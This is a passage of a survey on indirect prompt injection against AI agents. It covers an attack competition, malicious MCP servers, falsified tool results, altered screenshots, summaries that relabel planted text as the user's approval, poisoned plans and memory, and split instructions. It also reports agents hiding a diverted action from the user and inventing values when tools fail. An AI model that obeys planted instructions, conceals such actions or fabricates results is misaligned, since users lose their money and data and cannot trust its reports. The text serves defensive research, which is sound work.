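*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes from Britain and the United States. People wrote the attacks, saw how the agents responded and tried again, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

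The organisers prepared 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for computer-use agents. Each begins with a conversation in which the agent has already started an innocent task. The participant fills a gap in the last piece of outside content. In the computer-use scenarios, the gap might be in the sidebar or an advertisement on a booking system, an approval page or a content-moderation dashboard. The participant sees the whole conversation and knows which harmful action to aim for. The agent then has one turn, in which it may take several actions.

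The harmful action is always close to what the agent is already doing. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program tested whether the agent had performed the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer kept the action hidden from the user. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 required both checks, seven required only the first and two required only the second.

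The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Setting | Attack success rate, all models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.82% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 16.2% | 1.1% |
| Coding | 2.51% | not stated | not stated |

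Computer use was in the middle overall, but both the weakest and the strongest model did worse there than with tool calls. Three of the 13 models couldn't process images, so they weren't tested in this setting. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2.96% to 3.31% for the computer-use rate. The interval is narrow because there were many attempts, but there were only eight scenarios, and about 50 participants accounted for 88% of the activity across the competition. Different scenarios or participants could have produced a rate well outside that interval.

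The requirement for concealment also lowers the figures considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 met them in about 24% of the cases where it took the action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Telling users that their file has gone to an attacker is useful, but it does not recover the file.

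The competition is weak evidence against the idea that a claim of necessity makes a command harder to reject. A language model sorted the attempts by strategy, and those that presented the harmful action as necessary for the user's goal succeeded 3.1% of the time, slightly below the overall rate. The most successful strategy, at 4.3%, was planting fake reasoning in the style of the model's own thoughts, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models act on such text. But these rates don't isolate the effect of each strategy, because an average attempt used about four and different people used different ones. Every harmful action was also related to the task, so attackers who never mentioned necessity still had part of its benefit. A controlled comparison would need to keep the action constant and change only the reason given for it.

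### Why a low rate can still matter

An attack success rate of about 1%, like the one Anthropic reported for its browser agent, can add up over many exposures. If each exposure to an attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ exposures is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Even at 0.5%, the rate for the strongest model in the competition, it is 39%.

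An exposure here means an encounter with an attack, not with a web page. The crawl suggests that an agent reading pages at random would encounter about one planted instruction per 100,000 pages, and it would probably just be a request for nonsense. An agent that handles Bob's email could encounter 100 attacks much sooner, because anyone can write to him with almost no effort.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. Imagine that 1% of attack texts always work on an agent and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is 1%. Sending the agent 100 different texts gives about a 63% chance of at least one success, as before, but sending 100 copies of one randomly chosen text gives only a 1% chance. An attacker who first tests the texts on the same model and then sends one that worked succeeds every time.

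Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again. New attempts succeeded far less often, so some attack texts are much more effective than others and worth reusing. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.5% per attempt, but participants eventually broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. A sample of 44 attacks that had worked on it succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models, so an attacker may not need access to the target agent.

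Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, which is too reassuring. Participants knew more than a real attacker normally would, and the organisers had asked for additional filters to be turned off. Both should raise the rates. But the rates also include every failed experiment, which lowers them, and a patient attacker would send only the final version.

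### Why the rates can't be compared

Each of the three tests reports a percentage of successful attacks, but the percentages measure different things.

| | Evtimov and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Simple, written by hand | One general pattern, adapted to each site and task | Whatever the participants tried |
| Success | Partial and complete success counted separately | Harmful result in at least one of three runs | Harmful action, usually also hidden from the user |
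| Share of | Test cases | Test cases | All attempts, including practice |
| Result | Up to 86% partial success | 7.6% to 66.2%, by agent | 0.5% to 8.5%, by model |

The effect can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the competition (0.5% overall and 1.1% in computer use) but the highest in Liao and colleagues' end-to-end test (83%). Both rates are correct, but the competition rate is a share of all the attacks that hundreds of people tried, while the end-to-end rate is a share of 46 proven attacks in tasks where the user wanted the agent to follow instructions from a website.

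Counting rules alone can change a rate by a factor of three. Operator's 7.6% is the share of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded. Its rate per run could be anywhere from about 2.5%, if each of those cases succeeded only once, to 7.6%, if they succeeded every time. The other differences, such as the choice of harness or whether the model may reason before acting, can't be converted so simply.

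Even the ranking of models may differ from one safety test to another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.10, no better than chance. The benchmarks cover three different risks, including prompt injection and willingness to help with harmful requests, so some disagreement is natural. Two benchmarks devoted to injection might agree better.

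## Compromised tool output

In the attacks on retrieved text, the tools worked properly, and the browser showed the email or forum post as its author had written it. But a tool can also return something false, or another program can alter a true result on its way to the model. Chen and colleagues list compromised tool output separately from retrieved text when they describe what an agent observes.

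### Three routes to the same wrong number

Suppose Bob asks his agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the agent needs the supplier's bank account number. It could end up with a wrong number in three ways:

- *An honest tool returns hostile content.* The agent searches Bob's files and finds an invoice. The search worked, but an attacker sent that invoice and Bob saved it with the others.
- *A compromised tool returns false results.* The agent asks a connected accounting service for the supplier's details. An attacker controls the service, which returns the attacker's account number.
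- *Something alters the channel.* The agent runs a shell command that prints the number from Bob's own records. The command prints the right number, but another program changes it before the harness passes it to the model.

In each case the model receives the same wrong number with the same tool-result label. The cases differ in how much else the attacker controls, which determines where the agent could find the right number.

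| Case | What the attacker controls | What remains sound | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| File search finds a hostile invoice | The text of one file | The search, so the file really does say this; any record the attacker can't write to | Output from a trusted tool deserves the same trust as the tool |
| Accounting service lies | Everything the service returns, and its description of itself | Bob's request; sources the service can't change | A result in the right format, with no commands in it, is safe to use |
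| Shell output changes in transit | What the model receives | The records on disk; anything that reaches the model by another route | A tool that passed inspection guarantees what the model reads |

The remedies also differ. If the shell tool signed its output cryptographically, the harness could detect a change in transit, because the attacker couldn't produce a valid signature for the altered number. Signatures wouldn't expose a dishonest accounting service, which would sign its own false answer. If an attacker took over the shell tool itself, even the records on disk might be unsafe, since the tool could edit them and then accurately report the altered contents.

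A false result may also come from the agent. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that when an agent tells a user about three emails from Alice concerning a deadline, the user trusts that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three messages, and that the description fits them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed asserted a value anyway, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt, naming a failure state, cut the rate about tenfold. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces such inventions to the moment the agent first accepts faulty data without noticing the problem. An attacker who could only blank out results in transit might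 therefore still cause false answers, though the failures in the last two papers do not seem to have involved an attacker.

### Malicious connected services

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting language models to tools and data. A service's provider writes a program called an MCP server. When an agent connects, the server sends the names and descriptions of its tools, and the harness puts these into the model's context. The model can then request a call, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

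An MCP server's author writes both the tool description, which the model reads before any call, and the result. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) considers an attacker who controls a server's code and documentation and follows the protocol correctly, while everyone else involved is honest. Following the protocol does not show that a server is honest, because, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026), current MCP implementations cannot check a server's claims against its underlying data.

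Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, tested attacks through MCP on five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a malicious server hid instructions in the description of its own tool, the attack succeeded 64% of the time. When the description tried to make the agent misuse a different, trusted server, the rate was 52%, although GPT-4o refused every time. The rate was highest of the three, at 81%, when a legitimate server fetched a web resource containing hostile instructions.

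In one of their examples, a tool for looking up the price of a cryptocurrency had a description that told the model to reduce the price by 10% before reporting it. This doesn't quite test how models handle false data, because the model had to falsify the price itself and could refuse the instruction. A real attacker who ran the server could just return the lower price, leaving the model no instruction to refuse. The 64% therefore measures obedience to planted commands and is little evidence of how readily models believe a false result.

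Users may do little to keep malicious servers out. Song and colleagues showed 20 people, most of them with some experience of AI or software, a simulated directory of 13 servers, four of them malicious. When asked to choose servers for a travel-planning agent, 15 picked at least one malicious server. They chose about three servers each, and a random choice of three would include at least one malicious server 71% of the time, so the participants did no better than chance. After the researchers told them that four servers were malicious, one person found all four and eight found none.

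The researchers also submitted a server to three real directories and stated openly in its documentation that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three accepted it, and one labelled it "safe to use". The server did nothing harmful, so a code scan could reasonably have passed it, but the directories evidently didn't act on the documentation.

A server's good record is weak evidence as well. Some of the test servers in *MCPShield* (2026) behave properly at first and turn malicious between the fifth and fifteenth call. Song and colleagues note that MCP doesn't prevent a server from changing its tool descriptions after the user has installed it, and that common ways of launching servers download the code again each time. The code a user runs may therefore differ from the code they inspected.

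### False data without commands

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of the accounting service that returns false results. They gave 14 models real tools, changed only the part of each result that mattered to the answer, and added no instructions. The tools were a web search for 418 factual questions, a sub-agent that summarised documents, and a code executor for 300 arithmetic problems.

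For the code executor, they replaced each true output $o$ with

$$o' = s\,o\,r \quad \text{or} \quad o' = \frac{s\,o}{r}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

where $s$ is 1 or −1 and decides whether the sign flips. In the more plausible condition, $p$ ranged from 1 to 100, so the number could at most double or halve. With $p = 20$, for example, a true result of 50 might become 60.

The table shows results for plausible falsehoods, in percent. Adoption is how often false content returned by a tool appeared in the agent's final answer. The last column shows adoption only for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

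| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption | Adoption where the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Trusting a search engine over memory is often sensible, so the last column is the more worrying one. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several gave a different answer after seeing falsified search results. Newer and stronger models had the same weakness, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopting the false answer about half the time on a subset of the search questions.

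The tool channel itself seems to add credibility in some cases. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false calculations when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. This resembles the inverted ranking that Gros and Gleave found with judges. For search results, the source made little difference (75.4% from the tool, 77.4% from the user). The conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call.

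Many agents used false content even when their reasoning included signs of a problem. In the code tasks where two Qwen models adopted a false number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 87.9% of the time and often included the correct value. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user.

When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, adoption of false answers fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code. The small effect is understandable, because they had fixed one false answer for each question, so a second search would return it again. Labelling search results as low-reliability only reduced adoption to 70.3%.

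In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used software that sits between an agent and its tools to insert falsehoods into the tools' responses. In one experiment, five older models judged whether claims were true, using ten retrieved passages. Without an attack, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. With one false passage out of ten, this rose to 40.2%, not counting cases where the agent declined to decide, and with five it was 57.9%. Plain, neutral wording misled the models more than formal prose full of citations.

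The researchers also added fake papers to a real citation network, so that following the references led in circles. GPT-4o entered these traps in 94.6% of runs. An attacker can therefore waste an agent's time without getting it to accept a false claim.

### Screenshots as tool output

Screenshots are also tool output, so they aren't a neutral check on what other tools report. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested five open-source agents that run on a computer and operate a connected Android phone. Four of them saved each screenshot to storage that other apps could access, then copied it to the computer. A malicious app with permission to use that storage could change the screenshot before it was copied.

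The attack worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials on each of the four agents. A trial counted as a success if the model read the inserted text or recognised an inserted icon, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would have acted on the change. In a separate demonstration, the researchers combined the altered screenshot with other weaknesses and got one agent to run a command on the connected computer.

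Here, Bob could see the genuine display on his phone while the model worked from a different picture. The screen does not have to change, unlike in the timing attacks that Xu studied, where the screenshot was accurate when the harness took it and the screen changed afterwards.

The fifth agent sent the image straight to the computer without saving it on the phone, so there was no file to alter. Zhang and colleagues recommend this design. They also suggest comparing several screenshots taken in quick succession, but that would fail if the attacker altered all of them in the same way. The study covers third-party Android agents, and other harnesses may handle screenshots more safely.

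### When a second source helps

Let $F_1$ be the event that an attacker has falsified one source, and $F_2$ the event that the attacker has falsified another to match. The probability that both support the same lie is

$$P(F_1 \cap F_2) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)$$

If two sources each have a 10% chance of being false and are independent, the chance that both are false is 1%. If the same person writes both, the probability that the second is false given that the first is false, $P(F_2 \mid F_1)$, may be close to 1, so the second source adds almost no evidence.

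A web page's author influences both the page and its accessibility tree, so comparing the two may not reveal an attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a check in which a second model compares a proposed click with the DOM. The check caught clicks on an advertisement as long as the DOM labelled the area "Advertisement". It failed when the advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, because the notice's frame replaced that label in the DOM. Asking another model to inspect the screenshot didn't solve the problem either, because it was hard to catch the attack without also blocking legitimate actions.

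Comparing two views of a page can still expose tampering that affects only one of them. In *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), a program allows an action only if evidence from the DOM, the visible text or the accessibility tree supports it. When the researchers removed the check that compares the tree with the DOM, attacks that inserted false elements into the tree got through 25% of the time. The comparison doesn't help if the page's author puts the same false element in both the tree and the DOM.

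For Bob's payment, the bank's record of earlier transfers to the supplier is a much better check, because neither the sender of the false invoice nor the accounting service can write to it. But the check also depends on how the agent reads the record. If it reads the bank's website through altered screenshots, the attacker can change the number there too. And if the supplier is new, the bank has no earlier transfer to compare, so Bob might have to phone the supplier on a number he already trusts. A later section covers how a system can let a trusted source endorse an untrusted value.

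### Whether agents notice contradictions

Agents may not use an independent source even when they have one. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial collections of websites with 15,476 articles in total, and asked six models 587 questions about them. In the attack condition, they put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the true articles remained available and the agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. The agents rarely searched much further when sources conflicted, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

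Agents do somewhat better when their instructions tell them to compare records. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks that involved no attacker. In the personal-assistant tasks, an old contact record conflicted with a newer one, and the agent had to reconcile them before sending a message. Success ranged from 23.0% to 79.7%. In the retail tasks, a customer's email address matched the database but the name didn't, and success ranged from 11.8% to 73.1%. No model was reliable across all the types of conflict.

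A verification tool can also give a model false confidence if its check is incomplete. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the records were spatially impossible, but none of the 11 models challenged them. Some called a verification tool that checked only the timing, accepted its approval and reported full confidence. Others explained the problem away, for example as something "likely in transit".

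These experiments use text and databases. The closest test with screens, *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), includes instructions that contradict the screenshot, such as a request to click a red icon when the icon is blue. No published experiment seems to give a computer-use agent a tool result that contradicts the screen and require it to work out which is wrong.

Such an experiment could have the accounting service report an invoice as paid while the accounting program on the screen shows it as unpaid. The researchers would need to vary which source was false and include cases where both were correct. Otherwise, an agent that always believed the screen, or one that distrusted everything, could score well. *MemToC* (2026) similarly argues that when a tool conflicts with a model's memory, recording only which source the model follows can't separate useful deference from harmful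 deference. The researchers should also give the agent a third source that the attacker couldn't alter, and measure whether the agent consulted it before paying.

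## How a false observation carries into later steps

An agent can act on a false statement long after leaving the page where it read it. By then the agent may have rewritten the statement several times, and each rewrite can omit the statement's source.

Take Bob's payment of the supplier's invoice again, and suppose the wrong account number comes from an attacker's email claiming that the supplier has changed banks. The false statement can move through the agent like this:

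1. *History.* The screenshot of the email enters the context as a tool result. The model then writes in its reasoning that the supplier has a new account. The context now holds a second copy of the claim, under the model's own role tag.
2. *Summary.* The context fills up, so the harness replaces the old messages with a summary. The summary lists the account number next to Bob's instructions, and the screenshot of the email is gone.
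3. *Plan.* The agent's to-do list includes paying the invoice to the new account.
4. *Long-term memory.* The agent saves the number under the supplier's name. Next month, in a session that never opens the email, it retrieves the note.
5. *Final report.* The agent tells Bob that it has paid the supplier at its current account.

The source label weakens when the model copies the email's claim into its reasoning, and disappears when the claim goes into a summary that doesn't mention the email. After that, the claim looks like something the agent found out for itself. Because of role confusion, even the copy in the model's reasoning may carry more weight than the email did.

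### Summaries that change the speaker

Any agent that runs for long enough needs to replace old messages with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested this step in nine open-source coding harnesses. Five of them join the conversation into one string, with a plain-text label for each speaker, before a model summarises it. An attacker can type the same label into a web page, and the model can't reliably tell the forged label from a real one. The other four harnesses keep each message's role in a separate field, which the text of a page can't change.

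Dabirsiaghi planted text in tool output that falsely claimed the user had already approved a setup command. The summary recorded this as the user's own approval in 87% to 100% of runs on the flattening harnesses and in no runs on the other four, with 15 runs per harness. The forged label on the claim caused most of these errors. In a separate test of pi, a flattening harness, the summary attributed the claim to the user in 87% of runs with the label and 6% without it.

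The 0% result is less reassuring for Bob's payment because it means only that no summary attributed the approval to the user. The planted text often still reached the summary, attributed to a document. A planted approval helps the attacker only if it seems to come from Bob, but a planted account number can misdirect the payment even when the summary attributes it to a document.

Summarising again doesn't remove the error. Over five rounds on pi, the share of summaries that attributed the claim to the user stayed at 67%. Agents acted on a false approval in the summary as often as on a real one. With either kind, they ran the command in five of five trials after a short session and in two of five after a long one.

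Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole sequence on the real pi program. In one recorded run, the agent inspected the setup script, listed its risks and declined to run it. The summary kept the risks but added that the user had approved the script. When the user asked what was next, the agent ran the script within two seconds. This reversal happened in three of six runs with the forged line and in none of five without it. In a sixth run without it, the agent ran the script before any compaction. If the forged line made no difference, all three reversals would still fall in the runs with the line about one time in eight by chance, so these runs are better as an illustration than as an estimate of the rate.

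### Corrupted plans

An error in an agent's plan is especially damaging because the agent treats the plan as a list of things it has already decided to do. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two web agents running mainly on GPT-4o. Browser-use chooses one step at a time from the user's goal and its stored history. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of subtasks and a separate component that carries them out in the browser. The researchers edited the stored history or plan directly, without changing the user's instruction or the web pages. In 45 web tasks, they planted steps meant to make the agent send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site.

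Without defences, attacks through web pages and through stored context both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then marked retrieved text as data and added safety rules to the system prompt. On Agent-E, attacks through web pages then succeeded much less often, but a single edit to the plan still succeeded 46% of the time. On Browser-use, an edit to the stored history succeeded 63% of the time. This makes sense because marking retrieved text doesn't protect the agent from an altered plan that it takes to be its own.

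These rates are for planted steps that led plausibly from the user's task to the attacker's goal. On Browser-use, planted steps unrelated to the task succeeded only 19% of the time. In a separate test of Agent-E, planted opinions that fit the topic got into the answer 94.7% of the time. Planted factual errors got in 18.7% of the time, probably because the agent could check the facts.

Patlan and colleagues describe their attacker as having minimal access, which is hard to accept because someone who can edit an agent's stored plan has much more power than a stranger who can send an email. They suggest that insecure local storage, outside cloud services or malicious browser extensions could provide that access. Their results show how far agents rely on their stored plans, but not how often a web page can corrupt one. An earlier paper from the same group, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*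 (2025), calls such editing direct memory injection. In indirect memory injection, the attacker needs no access to the storage, because the agent reads the hostile text and stores it.

Dabirsiaghi's 2026 experiments provide some evidence on the indirect route. In one, tool output contained a fake user instruction not to touch a certain folder. A fresh agent received the resulting summary and a task that required editing a file in that folder. Its plan avoided the file in 92% of cases, compared with 98% when the user had really given the instruction and 6% when nobody had. An attacker could use this to keep a reviewing agent away from a file with a backdoor in it.

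Long-term memory can carry a false observation from one task into later ones. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of an agent that reads a hostile web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, the note affects an unrelated task. In Louck's tests, undefended agents still carried out the attacker's action 51% to 61% of the time with up to eight other sessions in between. *PerMIT* (2026) concludes from similar attacks that defences which examine one turn at a time are insufficient.

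### Instructions in fragments

Because the history keeps earlier observations available, an attacker can split an instruction across several places. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, divided harmful instructions into two fragments, buried them in thousands of tokens of other text and added a cue to combine them. An automated search then revised the wording based on the target agent's responses, with up to 129 runs per attack. The agents used tools for email, GitHub and Slack, and the attacker wanted them to leak data, damage someone's reputation or delete something.

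| Attack | Average success rate, seven models |
|---|---|
| Complete instruction, adapted by the same search | 32.8% |
| Fragments, not adapted | 5.1% |
| Fragments in one retrieved text, adapted | 61.4% |
| Fragments in separate tool outputs, adapted | 40.7% to 47.6% |

The averages combine very different results across models. With the fragments in separate outputs, GPT-5.6-Luna never carried out the attack, while Ministral-3-14B did so in up to 96.3% of cases. The attack also depended on the surrounding text. On four models, adapted fragments succeeded 75.3% of the time with 8,000 tokens of filler and never without it.

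A filter that inspects one observation at a time could approve every tool output and still let through an instruction that exists only in the combination. The last row of the table is relevant here because both fragments are in one text, where a filter can examine them together. However, the main experiments didn't include a filter, and one might catch the cue, which is unusual in an email. Some fragments were also fairly complete. When the researchers removed one fragment from successful attacks, up to 29.3% still worked, depending on the model and setting.

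A filter that examined the whole history would have a better chance, but only if it ran before compaction. A summary could join the fragments into one sentence, but Dabirsiaghi deliberately left this out of the tests.

### A normal report after a diverted task

Bob may see only the agent's final message. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often that message conceals a successful attack. When the agent carries out the attacker's task, they call the success covert if the final message reveals neither the task nor its effects, and overt otherwise. The attack success rate is therefore the sum of a covert rate $C$ and an overt rate $O$.

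They tested four models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for banking, Slack, travel and office work, with 949 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's task. Without defences, their attack, which was designed to stay hidden, had a covert success rate of 17.9% to 38.5%, compared with 9.8% to 34.7% for the strongest older attack they compared it with.

These figures show how much Bob could learn from a normal report. If agents that resist the attack never mention the attacker's task, the probability that an agent with a normal report was diverted is

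$$P(\text{diverted} \mid \text{normal report}) = \frac{C}{1 - O}$$

The fourth column below applies this formula to the published rates. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success | Covert success | Diverted, given a normal report | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5 | 17.9 | 22.5 | 70.1 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 50.5 | 36.0 |
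| Qwen3 235B | 55.4 | 36.0 | 44.7 | 89.7 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8 | 38.5 | 42.4 | 73.2 | 45.6 |

For Gemini, reading a normal report lowers the probability of diversion only from 47.8% to 42.4%. Every run in this test contained an attack, so Bob's risk on an ordinary day would be far lower, but a normal report would still do little to reduce it.

A completed task is also weak evidence that no attack succeeded. The attacks made agents fail at the user's task more often, so a failure should make Bob somewhat more suspicious. But an agent can finish both his task and the attacker's in the same run. Value substitution doesn't involve a second task. The agent pays the invoice with only the account number wrong, then honestly reports that it has paid.

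Whether a successful attack stays covert seems to depend on what the agent does last. Lee, Kim and Lee examined 2,087 successful attacks of the older kinds. The agent returned to the user's task after finishing the attacker's in 67.7% of the covert attacks, but stopped at the attacker's task in 70.9% of the overt ones. A final response tends to describe the most recent work, so an agent that returns to the user's task is less likely to report the attack. When the researchers added text to the older attacks to send the agent back to the user's task, the covert success rate rose in every case, by up to 23.7 percentage points, partly because more attacks succeeded overall.

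Defences reduced the number of successful attacks but did not make the remaining ones easier to notice. One defence, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's task, cut the attack success rate on Qwen3 235B to 11.2%. The covert rate was 10.8%, so almost every successful attack was hidden.

GPT-4o decided which successes were covert. In a sample of 500, it labeled 198 as covert, compared with 201 for human reviewers and 214 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These totals are close, but the judges may still have disagreed about individual runs. Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, with a smaller check of one model on a second benchmark. The four models are fairly old, and they called tools instead of operating a screen. "Covert" also refers only to the final response, so Bob could still find an extra payment in his bank statement or notice it while watching the agent work.

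### Keeping the source attached

The simplest remedy for forged speakers is to have the harness keep roles in a separate field during compaction, or at least neutralise imitation labels before flattening. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that runs after the summary. The harness compares each claim attributed to the user with the user's real messages, which it still has, and marks the claim as unattributed if it more closely resembles untrusted text. This caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly marked 2% of legitimate claims. Requiring an exact match with the user's words caught nearly all the false attributions but rejected at least 72% of legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase.

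A stricter design would rebuild each summary from trusted records, copying Bob's instructions word for word and listing everything else with its source. Secure-CUA's sanitised history, covered in a later section, has a similar purpose.

Preserving the agent's own doubts also helps. Dabirsiaghi built histories in which the agent had already inspected a suspicious script and refused to run it. Most summaries kept those doubts, and the agent ran the script in only one of 40 attacked runs, even though the summaries usually kept the false approval too.

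For long-term memory, Louck proposes a label that rewriting can't improve. The memory system records the channel through which each item arrived, and a note inherits the lowest trust level among its sources:

$$\ell(\text{note}) = \min_i \ell(x_i), \qquad \text{untrusted} < \text{agent} < \text{trusted}$$

Here $x_i$ are the items the agent used to write the note. An account number from a stranger's email therefore stays untrusted however often the agent paraphrases it. The agent can't use it to make a payment unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact payment.

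Louck's benchmark of eight models included attacks disguised by rewriting, by passing through a trusted tool or by false corroboration. These succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with Louck's defence, which still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The labels also survived in Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites what it stores, because Louck kept them in a separate record. A competing approach modelled on *MemLineage* (2026), which blocks sensitive actions that derive from untrusted memories, let 47% of the disguised attacks through, though Louck tested his own version of it, not the original.

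The 0% follows partly from the design, since the rule forbids exactly the actions that the benchmark counts as attacks. It also depends on data being labelled correctly when it is written, which a computer-use agent would struggle to do. Bob's address book and a stranger's email both arrive as screenshots, so labelling by channel would mark both as trusted or both as untrusted. The method also doesn't prevent false answers, because it restricts only consequential actions. The agent could still tell Bob the wrong account number, and Bob could send the money there himself.

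Judging a memory by its content is less reliable. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a confident-sounding injection could earn a high trust score. According to *MemPoison* (2026), existing checks on what enters memory become much weaker when the attacker spreads the content over several entries or makes it lie dormant. *SMSR* (2026) applies cryptographic signatures to memory entries, but these have the same limit as signatures on tool output. They would expose edits like those Patlan and colleagues made, but not a false note that the agent itself had recorded as true.

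Keeping the raw observations lets someone trace a claim back to the email it came from, which is impossible once compaction has discarded the only copy. A log doesn't block anything by itself, and when Louck removed the decision log from the memory system, neither attack success nor usefulness changed. But the harness could use such a log to give Bob a list of what the agent did, with the source of each important value. An extra payment would then appear in the list even if the model's report left it out, and Bob would see that the account number came from an email.

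## Separating trusted from untrusted parts of the screen

Louck's labels for an agent's memory work only if the system knows where each piece of text came from, and a screenshot doesn't record that. Several research systems therefore try to sort the screen into trusted and untrusted parts before the agent acts on it, then hide the untrusted parts or limit what the agent can do with them.

### Why a screen is harder to divide than a tool response

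Suppose Bob's agent reads his email through a tool that returns each message as a record with a sender, a date and a body. The tool's developer defined those fields in advance, so a harness can mark every body as untrusted without reading it. The tool's definition also describes what a command such as `send_email` does, so the agent can plan its work before reading any messages.

A screen comes with no such definition of what the agent can do, so the agent has to look at the page to find out, and the page already contains other people's text. In *Prismata*, a design for confining web agents, Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) point out that the same click command could complete a purchase, reply to a review or open an advertisement, depending on the element it lands on. A model that read the whole page to decide which parts to trust would be reading the attacker's text as it decided.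 They call this the web entanglement problem.

Trusting or distrusting a whole site would be too coarse, because the same site can contain both trusted and untrusted elements. Seip and colleagues labelled 541 visible elements on eight GitHub pages as trusted and 544 as untrusted.

### Covering what outsiders wrote

The simplest remedy is masking, which covers the untrusted parts of an observation before the model that chooses actions sees it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* presents a version for web pages that works roughly like this:

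1. The site's owner marks every element whose content the owner can't vouch for, such as comments, reviews and listings from other companies. The mark is an attribute in the DOM.
2. A script in the page hides the content of each marked element and shows a placeholder in the same part of the page, with a name such as `merchant-name:3`.
3. The script keeps watching the page and covers marked elements that appear later.
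4. The harness sends the masked screenshot to the privileged model, which is the model that chooses actions in a two-model design.

If the privileged model needs information from the covered text, it can query a quarantined model, which reads the text but can't act. The next section covers these queries and their risks.

On Bob's product page, the privileged model would see the editing form with its Title and Description fields, a box marked as a review and a box marked as an advertisement. It can choose the Description field from this view, and the customer's sentence about the Title field can't affect the choice. Choudhary and colleagues also use the masked view for grounding, so the advertisement can't misdirect the click.

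The design assumes an attacker who can put any text or image into the untrusted regions and fully control the output of any model that reads them. The protection therefore depends on correct labels, not on how well the privileged model resists prompt injection. The design also leaves a gap when links lead to other sites. It lets the agent click covered links and buttons, so a stranger's link could take it to a page whose owner is dishonest.

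Labelling a site seems to take little work. On GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, the researchers needed 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site to cover all the untrusted regions. A CSS selector is a pattern that picks out page elements by features such as tag or class name, so one selector can cover every comment on a site.

### What masking costs

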